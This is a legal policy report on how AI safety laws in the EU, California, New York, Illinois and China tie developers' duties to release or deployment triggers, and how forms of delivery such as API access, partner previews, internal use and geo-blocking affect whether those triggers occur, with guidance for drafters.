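# How AI laws triggered by release or deployment can be avoided through the way a model is delivered, and how to draft against it

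## How AI models reach users and where legal duties begin

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus the code that runs it. Once training sets the weights, anyone who has the file and enough computing power can send the model requests and get back outputs such as text, images or computer code. The European Union, California and New York now have laws that require companies developing the most capable models to, among other things, assess the risks a model poses and report serious incidents.

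Duties under these laws usually begin after a model is built, at a trigger event that the legal texts describe in phrases like "placed on the market", "made available" or "deployed". Developers decide how a model reaches people, which gives them some control over whether and when the trigger occurs, and for which company. A developer might reserve its best model for its own engineers, sell access through another company's cloud service, or open it to a few dozen selected customers. Whether each of these counts as a trigger depends on how the statute defines its terms.

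### Forms of delivery

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) provides the usual classification of release options. It has six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through the cloud or an API, downloadable, and fully open. This scale is of limited use to a lawyer because two arrangements that are equally closed to the public can leave the weights and the records of use with different parties. The table therefore shows, for seven common forms of delivery, who has the weights, who can see the model's outputs, and what a regulator could learn without using legal powers to demand information.

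| Form of delivery | Who holds the weights | Who sees the outputs | What a regulator can observe unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights: anyone may copy the file and run it | Everyone who downloads it | Whoever runs the copy | The model itself, which officials can download and test; very little about its use |
| API: a customer's software sends requests to the developer's servers | The developer | The customer and, unless the terms exclude it, the developer | How the model behaves, by opening an account; published documentation |
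| Hosted chatbot: people use the model through a website or app | The developer | The user and the developer | The same, plus complaints and press reports from a large public |
| Cloud marketplace: a cloud company lists the model in its catalogue | The developer or the cloud company | The customer and, if the terms allow, the company running the service | The catalogue entry and the model's behaviour |
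| Copy on the customer's servers | The customer, perhaps in a form it cannot read | The customer | What the parties announce |
| Preview for chosen partners | Usually the developer | The partners and usually the developer | What the developer and partners publish |
| Use inside the developer's own company | The developer | The developer's staff | What the developer discloses |

Releasing a model's weights for download is irreversible, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which adds that outsiders can more easily modify such models and that monitoring their use is harder. Developers keep more control when they provide access through an interface. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the older idea of "structured access", the developer can enforce rules of use, watch for misuse and withdraw access.

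Cloud marketplaces are the form most likely to mislead, because either the developer or the cloud company may run the model. Anthropic sells its Claude models through Microsoft's Foundry catalogue, and customers pay through Microsoft's Azure Marketplace. According to *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the service whether it is hosted on Microsoft's infrastructure or Anthropic's. On Bedrock, the service run by Amazon's cloud company, AWS, the developer hands the model over. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS makes a full copy of the model in accounts that only AWS runs. The developer cannot access those accounts, so it cannot see the logs, the customers' requests or the outputs.

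New terms of service alone can also change who sees a model's outputs. In June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* page described a setting that allowed sharing with developers, which customers had to accept to use certain models. Under the November version, AWS kept requests and outputs for three Claude models for up to 30 days and could have its own staff review them, because the developer required human review as a condition of access. AWS did not pass the material on. A rule that assigns duties to "whoever can monitor use" might therefore have applied to the developer in June and to AWS in November.

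Putting a copy of a model on the customer's servers is in part an ordinary delivery of goods. Google, for example, will install its Gemini models in a customer's data centre. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes a connected version, in which Google manages the software on the customer's hardware, and an "air-gapped" version, which runs on Google-supplied hardware with no outside connection. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* refers to confidential computing, which shields data even while a machine is processing it, as protection for both the weights and the customer's requests. A customer may thus have the weights in its building without being able to read or copy them, so "holding" a model can mean possessing it without controlling it.

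Previews for chosen partners became prominent in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a group of companies and one foundation early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its models with strong hacking abilities. A developer can also offer the same model under both restricted and general access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted organisations and has the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, the version for general use, whose safeguards block or limit its performance in risky areas. Anyone applying a release-based law to the pair must first decide whether the law treats the weights or the product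 as what is released.

The last route is internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines this as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, once the system is doing real work there. The paper distinguishes it from development, when the system exists but is not yet in operation. A product on sale attracts user reports, press coverage, academic tests and scrutiny from competitors, whether or not its maker cooperates. Internal use attracts none of these, so a regulator may not know there is anything to ask about.

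One model can reach users by several of these routes at once. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Its developer, Stability AI, offered the weights for download, ran the model as a hosted service, and built a web application on top of that service. The EU AI Act would call the application an AI system, meaning a model combined with an interface or other software so that people can use it. Some duties in the Act apply to models and others to systems, so the way a model is delivered can also affect which duties apply.

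### Why the duties start at the market

AI law took the concept of market entry from product safety law, which has applied it for decades to toys, machines and medical devices. A product must meet the rules when the manufacturer passes the finished product to a distributor or buyer. The European Commission's *Placing on the Market of Medical Devices* (2010) explains that some transfer must take place, such as a sale, lease, gift or hire, and that finishing the manufacture is not enough. The transfer need not be physical, so a device still in the maker's warehouse may already be on the market if a buyer owns it.

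The moment is convenient for everybody because the product is complete enough for an inspector to test, an identifiable company is answerable for it, and the transaction leaves a record. It also determines which version of the rules applies. Under EU law, each individual item enters the Union market only once, and the European Commission advises manufacturers that the date of entry determines the requirements the item must meet.

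AI models fit this picture badly, partly because they can be used without changing hands. A customer who uses an API receives outputs, while the model file stays on the developer's machines. This arguably resembles hire. Under the European Commission's guidance on the AI Act, offering a model through an API, download, cloud service or integration into an application counts as placing it on the market, as do some internal uses. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

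An AI model also has no single date on which it is finished. A factory places each kettle it makes on the market once, whereas a developer can later alter its one model for all its customers together. In November 2026 Microsoft's catalogue listed Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, the oldest of which had come out only in June. Those models had version numbers, but Kwon and Casper point out that developers can continuously retrain systems in internal use and connect them to other tools, because no customers need a stable version. This leaves no natural point at which to check the systems again.

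The most awkward difference from ordinary products is that a model can have effects before anyone outside the company uses it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally in the weeks before announcing it and found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*. The work was defensive, but the model had this ability before it reached the market. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect that developers will normally use their most advanced systems in-house first and may never sell some of them.

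Product law partly covers use without sale, because some EU product rules also apply when someone puts a product into service. The Commission's 2010 paper gives the example of a professional who buys a medical device abroad, brings it home and uses it at work. The device must comply even though no one has placed it on the EU market. The AI Act also uses this second trigger, though for AI systems, and its reach depends on the statutory definitions.

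### Trigger, threshold and duty

People often confuse three parts of a law when they discuss whether it "covers" a model. The threshold determines which models or companies the law applies to, usually by size, revenue or capability. The trigger is the event that starts a duty. The duty is what the company must then do.

Suppose a company trains a text-writing model using 10^24 FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Under the European Commission's guidance, a model that can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train will normally count as a general-purpose AI model. The company's duties begin when it first offers the model in the Union. It must then, among other things, keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If it offered the same model only in Brazil, these duties would not be triggered.

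One law can contain several triggers. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that threshold or it becomes known that it will. The two weeks may well start in the middle of training, long before a release.

A company can avoid the threshold by stopping training just below it, or avoid the trigger by changing how it delivers the model. The distinction matters to drafters because lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP covers more models but still misses a large model whose delivery never legally counts as a release.

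### Avoidance, breach and coincidence

Suppose a statute's duties begin when a developer makes a model "available to the general public". One company opens a chatbot to everyone but files none of the documents the statute requires. This is a breach, and the remedy is enforcement. To stay outside the statute, a second company follows its lawyers' reading of the clause and admits customers only by application, but accepts nearly all who apply. If its lawyers are right, this is lawful avoidance, and regulators cannot enforce the statute against it unless a court reads the clause more broadly or the legislature rewrites it. A third company supplies its model to fifty hospitals because it has tested the model only for hospital work. It is also outside the statute, but it isn't avoiding it, because it would have sold to the same hospitals anyway.

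Officials have long considered this kind of avoidance. In its 2010 paper, the Commission explains that moving a device into the maker's own warehouse does not count as placing it on the market, because otherwise manufacturers could build up stock under the old rules and sell it for years after stricter ones took effect.

Companies mostly give reasons unrelated to any statute for how they deliver AI models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that general access to Mythos-level abilities is being held back for lack of strong enough safeguards against misuse. Google presents its on-site version of Gemini as a service to governments and firms that must keep their data under their own control. These are the companies' own accounts, but they are plausible, because a restricted release forgoes sales and customers do ask for on-site installation. Commercial motives can also push developers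 towards secrecy. Stix and colleagues argue that developers may reduce outside access to keep a competitive lead, for example by using their best systems to speed up their own research.

A company may have several motives for limiting access to a model, and an outsider can rarely separate them. It may have a sound safety reason for a limited preview and also be glad that a filing is not yet due. This report does not assume that developers act in bad faith. The hospital supplier and the company with the careful lawyers are in the same position as far as whether a law reaches the models it was meant to cover, and a drafter who wants to cover one and spare the other needs wording that distinguishes them.

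## Reading a trigger clause

Whether a delivery counts as a release usually depends on a definition near the front of the statute, away from the duty it controls. Legislatures give ordinary verbs such as "deploy" special meanings, which a reader who starts with the duty tends to miss. These meanings can also differ between laws. Under the EU AI Act, a "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses an AI system other than for private purposes, while in California a company "deploys" a model by supplying it to somebody else.

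The following clause is an invented example: "A developer shall publish a safety report before making a model available to the public in this State." A reader can establish what it covers by asking five questions.

1. What act counts? Here it is making a model available. "Selling" would leave out a free chatbot, while "using" would bring in work by the developer's own staff.
2. Who must receive the model? The clause requires "the public", which probably leaves out a contract with fifty hospitals. With "a third party" in its place, one hospital would be enough.
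3. Where must it happen? "In this State" could refer to the customer, the servers or the company's offices, and a drafter who means one of these should name it.
4. Who is responsible? "A developer" might be the company that trained the model or the company whose name is on the product. When a cloud company resells a model, these may be different firms.
5. What is excepted? The clause itself contains no exception, but there may be one in the definition of "model" or "developer", or in a separate section on scope.

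The duty begins only if the first four elements are all present and no exception applies, so changing any one of those elements can keep a delivery from triggering the duty. Triggers may differ between duties in the same statute, so it helps to repeat the exercise for each one.

### Supply on the EU market

The AI Act's main trigger depends on linked definitions. In *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, point (9) defines placing on the market as making a system or general-purpose model available on the Union market for the first time. Point (10) defines making available as supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.

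The trigger is therefore the act of supplying a model. Point (10) does not require supply to the public or a minimum number of customers, so supplying a single business customer is enough. The commercial activity condition creates a small exception for cases such as a hobbyist giving a model to a friend, but a company that gives its model away as part of its business is still covered.

The person responsible is the provider. Under point (3), a provider develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and also places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A laboratory that trains a model but supplies it to nobody does not meet the second condition. This is hard to reconcile with the duty to notify the Commission about the largest models, which falls on "providers" but can come due before any release.

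The Act's second trigger, putting into service, applies only to AI systems. Point (11) defines it as supplying "an AI system for first use directly to the deployer", or for the provider's own use in the Union, for the system's intended purpose. The definition does not mention general-purpose models. Similarly, under point (3), a provider can place either a model or a system on the market but can put only a system into service.

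Suppose a bank in Frankfurt trains a general-purpose model, builds a credit-scoring system on it and gives the system to its own loan officers. The bank has put the system into service, so it must meet the Act's requirements for such systems. The Act does not provide for putting a model into service. The bank owes the duties that apply to models only if it has placed the model on the market, and it has not supplied the model to anyone. The Commission's non-binding guidance narrows this gap by treating some internal uses as placing on the market.

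Two exceptions are easy to miss because they are outside points (9) to (11). Point (63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Under point (57), testing an AI system in real-world conditions does not count as placing it on the market or putting it into service, provided the test meets conditions set elsewhere in the Act.

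Point (63) also contains a phrase that gives limited protection against avoidance. A model counts as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". How a model is delivered therefore cannot stop it from being general-purpose, but the phrase leaves open whether a particular method of delivery counts as placing it on the market at all.

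### California's "deploy"

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers "frontier models", which are broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an online archive of AI laws, gives the definition of deployment that serves as the trigger in section 22757.11(e). Deploying a frontier model means making it "available to a third party" to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count as deployment.

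The list of purposes covers both hosted access, where the customer only uses the model, and downloadable weights, which the customer can copy. California's Act does not require commercial activity, so a gift from a non-profit laboratory would count. One recipient is enough, but the Act does not define "third party". It defines "affiliate" as a person or company under common control with another, but uses the term only when adding up revenue. A developer that supplies a model to its sister company can therefore argue that it has not deployed the model, and the definitions do not settle whether it has.

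The Act has no express territorial limit either. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two states' laws, notes that California courts generally presume that state law does not apply outside the state.

California's law places responsibility on the "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. Unlike in the EU, a company acquires this status before it has released anything. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

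Of the main duties, only the transparency report depends on deployment. A frontier developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators took part. "Catastrophic risk" means, roughly, a risk that the model will contribute, in one of several listed ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage.

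Other duties apply whether or not the company deploys anything:

- A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year.
- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.
- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
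- No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.

A large developer that keeps its best model in-house therefore avoids the transparency report but remains subject to most of the Act. The public loses the most, because the transparency report is the only document the Act requires a developer to publish about each model. The framework is also public, but it can describe the company's approach in general terms, and the summaries about internal use are confidential.

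### New York's two definitions

The New York legislature passed a wider trigger in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, defines "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make one foreseeably available to third parties. The definition excludes training or developing the model, evaluating that model or others, and complying with federal or state law.

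A developer can "use" a model without giving it to anyone, so on the plain wording it would have deployed a model by putting it to work in its own offices, for example to answer customers' emails or write billing software. The developer would first have had to adopt a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted copy. It could not have deployed the model at all if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the bill's term for mass casualties or damage of at least $1 billion. The definition of critical harm lists a developer's "use, storage, or release" of a model separately, which makes it harder for a company to argue that the definition of deployment as a whole was about release and that "use" meant use in a product.

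The governor signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and a replacement on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first text was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, which would have been 19 March. Its broad definition may therefore have been in force for about a week before the replacement moved the effective date to January 2027.

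The replacement, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's transparency report and its definition of "deploy". A developer's own use therefore no longer triggers any duty to publish information about a model. However, section 1428 adds a separate trigger. It bars a large frontier developer from acting to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in New York unless the developer has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. Those three verbs cover training and internal use as well as release, but the statement only has to identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts. It doesn't have to describe what the model can do. The more informative transparency report still depends on the narrower definition of "deploy".

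New York's law is more explicit than California's about territory. Section 1425 limits the whole law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The law therefore covers a company that trains a model in Texas and supplies it to one client in Manhattan, but not a company that trains and uses a model only in Texas.

The two texts also differ over who is responsible after a model is sold. Under the legislature's 2025 text, a buyer of all the intellectual property rights in a model would take over the seller's duties. Under the 2026 text, the frontier developer is whoever trained the model or began training it. A buyer apparently qualifies only if it does enough training of its own, even though section 1428 provides for a new filing when ownership of a model changes.

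Secondary accounts are unreliable on exact wording. Cooley says the original New York law required an annual independent audit and protected employees who report concerns. Neither provision is in the June 2025 bill, 6953-B, the version that the 2026 amendment expressly repeals. Bills go through several printed versions, so anyone applying the five questions should first check which one became law.

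### Illinois and China

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind when its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Act repeats California's definition of "deploy" but adds the word "researching" to the exception. Giving access to a model does not count as deployment if the primary purpose is "researching, developing, or evaluating the frontier model". The model itself has to be the subject of the research, so a university that studies how an unreleased model behaves seems to fall within the exception, but one that uses the model to study proteins does not.

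Illinois also copied New York's rule against developing, deploying or operating a model in the state without a filing, but it has no general clause on territory. It copied a drafting error as well, since the daily penalty for failing to file in both states applies to a person who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term neither law defines. A court would probably work out what the legislature meant, but a company could still dispute what the term means.

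China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued in 2023, apply under Article 2 to the use of generative AI to provide the public in China with services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content. The same article excludes companies, universities and other institutions that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public in China. Article 22 defines the provider as whoever offers the service, including through an API, so a company can be responsible for a service without having trained the model.

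The most important word in the Chinese text is "public", which the measures do not define. A developer that supplies a model to one manufacturer for internal use appears to fall outside the measures. If the manufacturer puts a chatbot on its website, it is offering a service to the public, and because the measures mention APIs, one could argue that the developer is too.

The table lists the five elements for each law. For the US states, it shows the trigger for the main publication duty, which applied to the safety protocol in New York's 2025 text and applies to the transparency report in the others.

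| Law | What act counts | Who must receive the model | Where | Who is responsible | What is excepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Supply in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free; for AI systems only, also putting into service | Anyone; no outside recipient if a provider puts a system into its own use | The Union market; for own use, in the Union | Whoever develops the model or system, or has it developed, and markets it (or puts the system into service) under its own name | Models in research, development or prototyping before reaching the market; some real-world tests of systems |
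| California SB 53 | Making a frontier model available | A third party, undefined | Not stated | Whoever trained the model or began to | Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text (repealed) | Using a frontier model, or making it foreseeably available | Nobody, for use; otherwise a third party | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Whoever trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such training, or bought all rights in the model | Training, developing, evaluating, legal compliance; academic research by accredited colleges |
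| New York RAISE Act, 2026 text | As in California | A third party, undefined | As in the 2025 text | As in California | As in California, plus academic research by New York colleges and a public research consortium |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | As in California | A third party, undefined | Not stated for the report | As in California | Access mainly for researching, developing or evaluating the model |
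| China's 2023 measures | Providing a service that generates content | The public, undefined | In China | Whoever provides the service, including through an API | Development or use with no service to the public in China |

Supplying one corporate customer is enough to trigger the EU and state laws if their other elements are met, but probably not China's. Only New York's repealed text and the EU's rule on putting AI systems into service clearly cover purely internal use.

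### Dates and powers in December 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers that placed a model on the market before that day have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the trigger date also determines the deadline. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model (Article 92), require a provider to restrict or withdraw it (Article 93), and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

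The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cobalt. Its best-known change delays the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, puts the delay at 16 months for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, to 2 December 2027, and 12 months for those in regulated products, to 2 August 2028. The guide also says the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

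The recitals to the amendment describe a narrower definition of "safety component" and new definitions for smaller companies, neither of which affects the market-entry terms. The legislature also used those terms in a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies to providers who place such a system on the market or put it into service, and to deployers who use one to generate such material.

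Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in December 2026. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and Cooley gives its maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's Attorney General will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can charge $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement. That office can also make rules, including further reporting requirements, so New York may be able to fill some gaps without a new statute.

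Illinois has the same maximum penalties and start date, but it phases in the duties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure filing and whistleblower protections begin in January 2027, and the framework and a yearly independent audit follow in January 2028. The Act sets no separate start date for the transparency report, so on its wording the report is due from 2027. Large developers would then have to summarise risk assessments made under a framework they are not required to have until 2028.

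The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still counted these three states in late October, and by early December Congress had not passed a law to displace theirs. China's measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and let regulators issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service.

For a company just large enough to count as a large frontier developer in the three states, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller developers may face no fine. In New York and Illinois, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, but the general penalty clauses apply only to large developers. Neither state lets private parties sue under its law.

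## API access, previews for selected customers and blocked regions

A customer who uses a model through an API never receives a copy of it. If a law's duties begin with the "supply" of a model, a developer could argue that it has supplied only the outputs. If that argument succeeded, the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would apply to downloadable weights and copies on customers' servers, but not to the hosted access through which many leading models are sold.

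The argument is weak, mainly because Article 3(10) of the Act covers supply for distribution "or use", and a customer can use a model without holding a copy. Recital 97 also lists APIs, along with software libraries, direct downloads and physical copies, as ways to place a model on the market. Recitals create no duties themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles of an EU law, so a court would need a strong reason to hold that offering a model through an API does not place it on the market. California's SB 53 avoids the problem by expressly covering access for use.

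### The Commission's nine examples

Paragraph 53 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives nine examples of placing a model on the market. Four repeat the recital. The Commission added access through a cloud service, a copy on the customer's own infrastructure, a chatbot on a website, an app in an app store, and some uses inside the developer's own company.

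Under Recital 97, a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and makes that system available or puts it into service. The provider then owes the duties for models as well as those for systems. This answers a developer who might object that people who open a chatbot are using a system and have not been supplied with a model. On this reading, the Frankfurt bank in the earlier example would also owe both sets of duties, although Article 3 alone does not lead to that result.

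The nine examples show that the technical channel does not matter, but they leave open how many people must have access and when access to a server in Virginia counts as access on the Union market. Seven of them include the condition that the model is made available "for the first time on the Union market", which is often the point in dispute. Only the download example refers to the public, since it requires a "public catalogue, hub, or repository", while a copy on "a customer's own infrastructure" needs just one customer. On the open questions, the Commission refers readers to the Blue Guide (its 2022 notice on EU product rules) and to case-by-case assessment.

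The guidelines are not binding, but they carry weight because the Commission alone enforces the duties for general-purpose models and has said it will base enforcement on this interpretation. A developer with a narrower reading may be right, but it would have to persuade the Commission or challenge a decision in court, with a large fine at stake. Enforcement has begun, and the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

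The Commission can also revise the guidelines without new legislation, so anyone relying on paragraph 53 should check the date of the text. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. These dates are probably errors, because the content it describes matches the text of 18 July 2025. In May 2026 the European Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), listed only the 2025 text.

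### Access for a few named customers

Suppose a developer in California invites forty companies to use an unreleased model through its API. One of them, a Danish shipping line, pays for each request and uses the model to plan routes. One business customer is enough under Article 3(10), so the developer has probably placed the model on the market by supplying the shipping line. Paragraph 57 of the guidelines supports this reading, because under it a developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available to "a downstream actor" in the Union, meaning a company that builds on the model.

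Making the preview free would not change this, because a preview meant to win customers is still a commercial activity. Calling it research might help, but only if that is accurate. Article 3(63) excludes models in research, development or prototyping, and the Act also has a general carve-out for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The general carve-out does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* points out.

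Both exclusions apply only "before" the model is placed on the market, so neither settles whether the preview itself places it there. The developer also has to show that the customer is really doing research or testing, which would not cover a shipping line that sends its vessels along routes the model produces.

Under SB 53, a preview avoids the trigger only if the developer gives access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". The exception clearly covers an outside laboratory that tests the model for dangerous abilities, but it clearly does not cover the shipping line, which uses the model to evaluate routes.

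Most disputes would fall between these cases. For example, a software company might get six weeks of free access on condition that it runs a set of trial tasks and logs every failure, and be allowed to keep any code the model writes. "Primary" allows for a secondary purpose, so the company's own benefit does not by itself rule out the exception. The Act's text, as AGORA reproduces it, lists no factors for deciding which purpose is primary and does not specify whose purpose counts. Grammatically, it is the developer's purpose in giving access, but the best evidence of that purpose is what the developer allowed the recipient to do.

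The table sets out the kinds of evidence that a court or the state's Attorney General could reasonably use.

| Evidence | Suggests development or evaluation of the model | Suggests ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The recipient must run tests and report the results | The recipient may use the model for its own work, and feedback is optional |
| Payment | The developer pays the recipient, or nobody pays | The recipient pays according to volume |
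| Outputs | They go back to the developer, or the recipient discards them after scoring | The recipient keeps them and relies on them |
| Choice of recipients | They are skilled at testing models | They need the model, or are important customers |
| Duration | Access ends when the tests do | Access continues until general release, or has no end date |
| Later decisions | The developer changes the model or its release plans in response | The results affect nothing the developer does |

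The label "research preview" proves little if the contract lets customers use the model for ordinary work. Payment is not decisive either, since a university might pay for the computing its tests use. Most of the useful evidence is in contracts and usage records, so an official who has read only the public announcement often cannot tell whether the exception applies.

The exception saves little work for a developer that already plans to publish a full "system card", the document that leading developers commonly publish with a new model. If the developer treats the preview as a deployment, it must publish a transparency report, but SB 53 lets it include the required information in the system card. The exception matters most to a developer that doesn't want to publish anything yet.

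### Blocked regions and foreign contracts

A developer that does not want to supply the EU can refuse connections from European internet addresses (geo-blocking), turn away European customers, or forbid European use in its terms. A real exclusion keeps the model off the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes even the early duty to notify the AI Office as covering the largest models "to be placed on the EU market", so a company that never intends to offer its model there can argue that it has nothing to notify.

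Where the parties sign a contract matters much less. Article 2(1)(a) applies to any company that places a model on the Union market, wherever it is established. If a Texan developer and a German manufacturer sign in Houston, under Texan law, for access by engineers in Munich, the developer is still supplying a model for use in the Union. The case is harder if a Texan customer's Munich office connects through the company's network in Texas. The traffic reaches the developer's servers from Texas, so a geo-block will not stop it. Whether the developer has supplied the Union market probably depends on what it knew and what its contract allowed.

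The guidelines deal specifically with a model that enters the Union inside another company's product. Suppose an American developer licenses a model to a Canadian company, which builds it into recruitment software and sells the software in Spain. Under paragraphs 58 and 59:

1. The model counts as placed on the Union market once the software goes on sale in Spain.
2. The American developer is normally the model's provider and owes the duties, although it has no Spanish customers.
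3. If the developer has excluded distribution and use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use within other companies' systems, the Canadian company becomes the provider instead.

An exclusion clause thus moves the duties to another company. But the Canadian company may know too little about the model's training to write the technical documentation or the summary of training material. *The EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, says there is "a degree of legal fiction" in expecting users who become providers of high-risk systems to take on duties that depend on knowledge or control of the system. That objection applies at least as strongly here.

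The guidelines do not state what makes an exclusion clear and unequivocal. A contract term backed by a geo-block is stronger evidence than a term alone. If the developer keeps accepting payment from a customer that openly sells in Spain, the term will look like a formality.

### When only the output reaches the Union

Geo-blocking controls where people can access a model, but not where they later use its outputs. Article 2(1)(c) addresses this by extending the Act to providers and deployers outside the Union where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Slaughter and May trace the clause to a concern about avoidance. Without it, an organisation could avoid the Act by sending European data abroad, having an AI system process it there and bringing back the results.

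The wording covers much more than that arrangement. Slaughter and May suggest that if a single AI-generated item made in India or the United States is shared on social media in Europe, the original provider could fall within the Act. The Commission narrowed the clause in its guidelines on the Act's transparency duties, such as labelling AI-generated content. According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" use in the Union should not by itself trigger those duties for a provider. A deployer abroad is covered if it foresees that people in the Union will see and use the content, but not if the content arrives through channels it neither foresaw nor controlled.

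This helps, but it leaves providers unsure how to show that a use was unauthorised. Slaughter and May note that other Commission guidance suggests restrictions in the terms of use may not be enough. The guidelines will also apply only once the Commission formally adopts them in all languages, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July.

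Article 2(1)(c) is a poor fit for general-purpose models. The clearest reason is that it mentions only AI systems, whereas Article 2(1)(a) covers those who place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the market, so the omission appears deliberate.

The difference also has a practical reason. An AI system has an interface and usually a particular task, so someone can often foresee where its output will be used. A recruitment tool that ranks applicants for a job in Lyon, for example, produces output for use in Lyon. The company that trained the underlying model may have thousands of business customers and not know where their outputs end up. Its duties also concern the model as a whole, so it could not sensibly write technical documentation or a summary of training data for the one output that reached France.

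This leaves a gap in the coverage of model developers. Suppose a consultancy in Singapore uses a geo-blocked American model to write market reports for clients in Paris. Article 2(1)(c) can cover the consultancy as a deployer, because the output of its AI system is used in the Union. But the model's developer has not supplied the Union market, and the rule in paragraph 58 does not apply because nobody has placed a system on that market or put one into service there. Even if the developer also provides the system, for instance as a chatbot, Article 2(1)(c) makes it responsible for the system but does not clearly impose the duties for models, which include assessing systemic risks.

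### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 raised nearly all of these questions. The company began with eleven outside launch partners and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, participants could use the model through Anthropic's API or three cloud services. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, a token being a short piece of text. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits, so many participants may have paid little or nothing. It described the release as a "gated research preview", and Google Cloud offered the model to selected customers as a "Private Preview".

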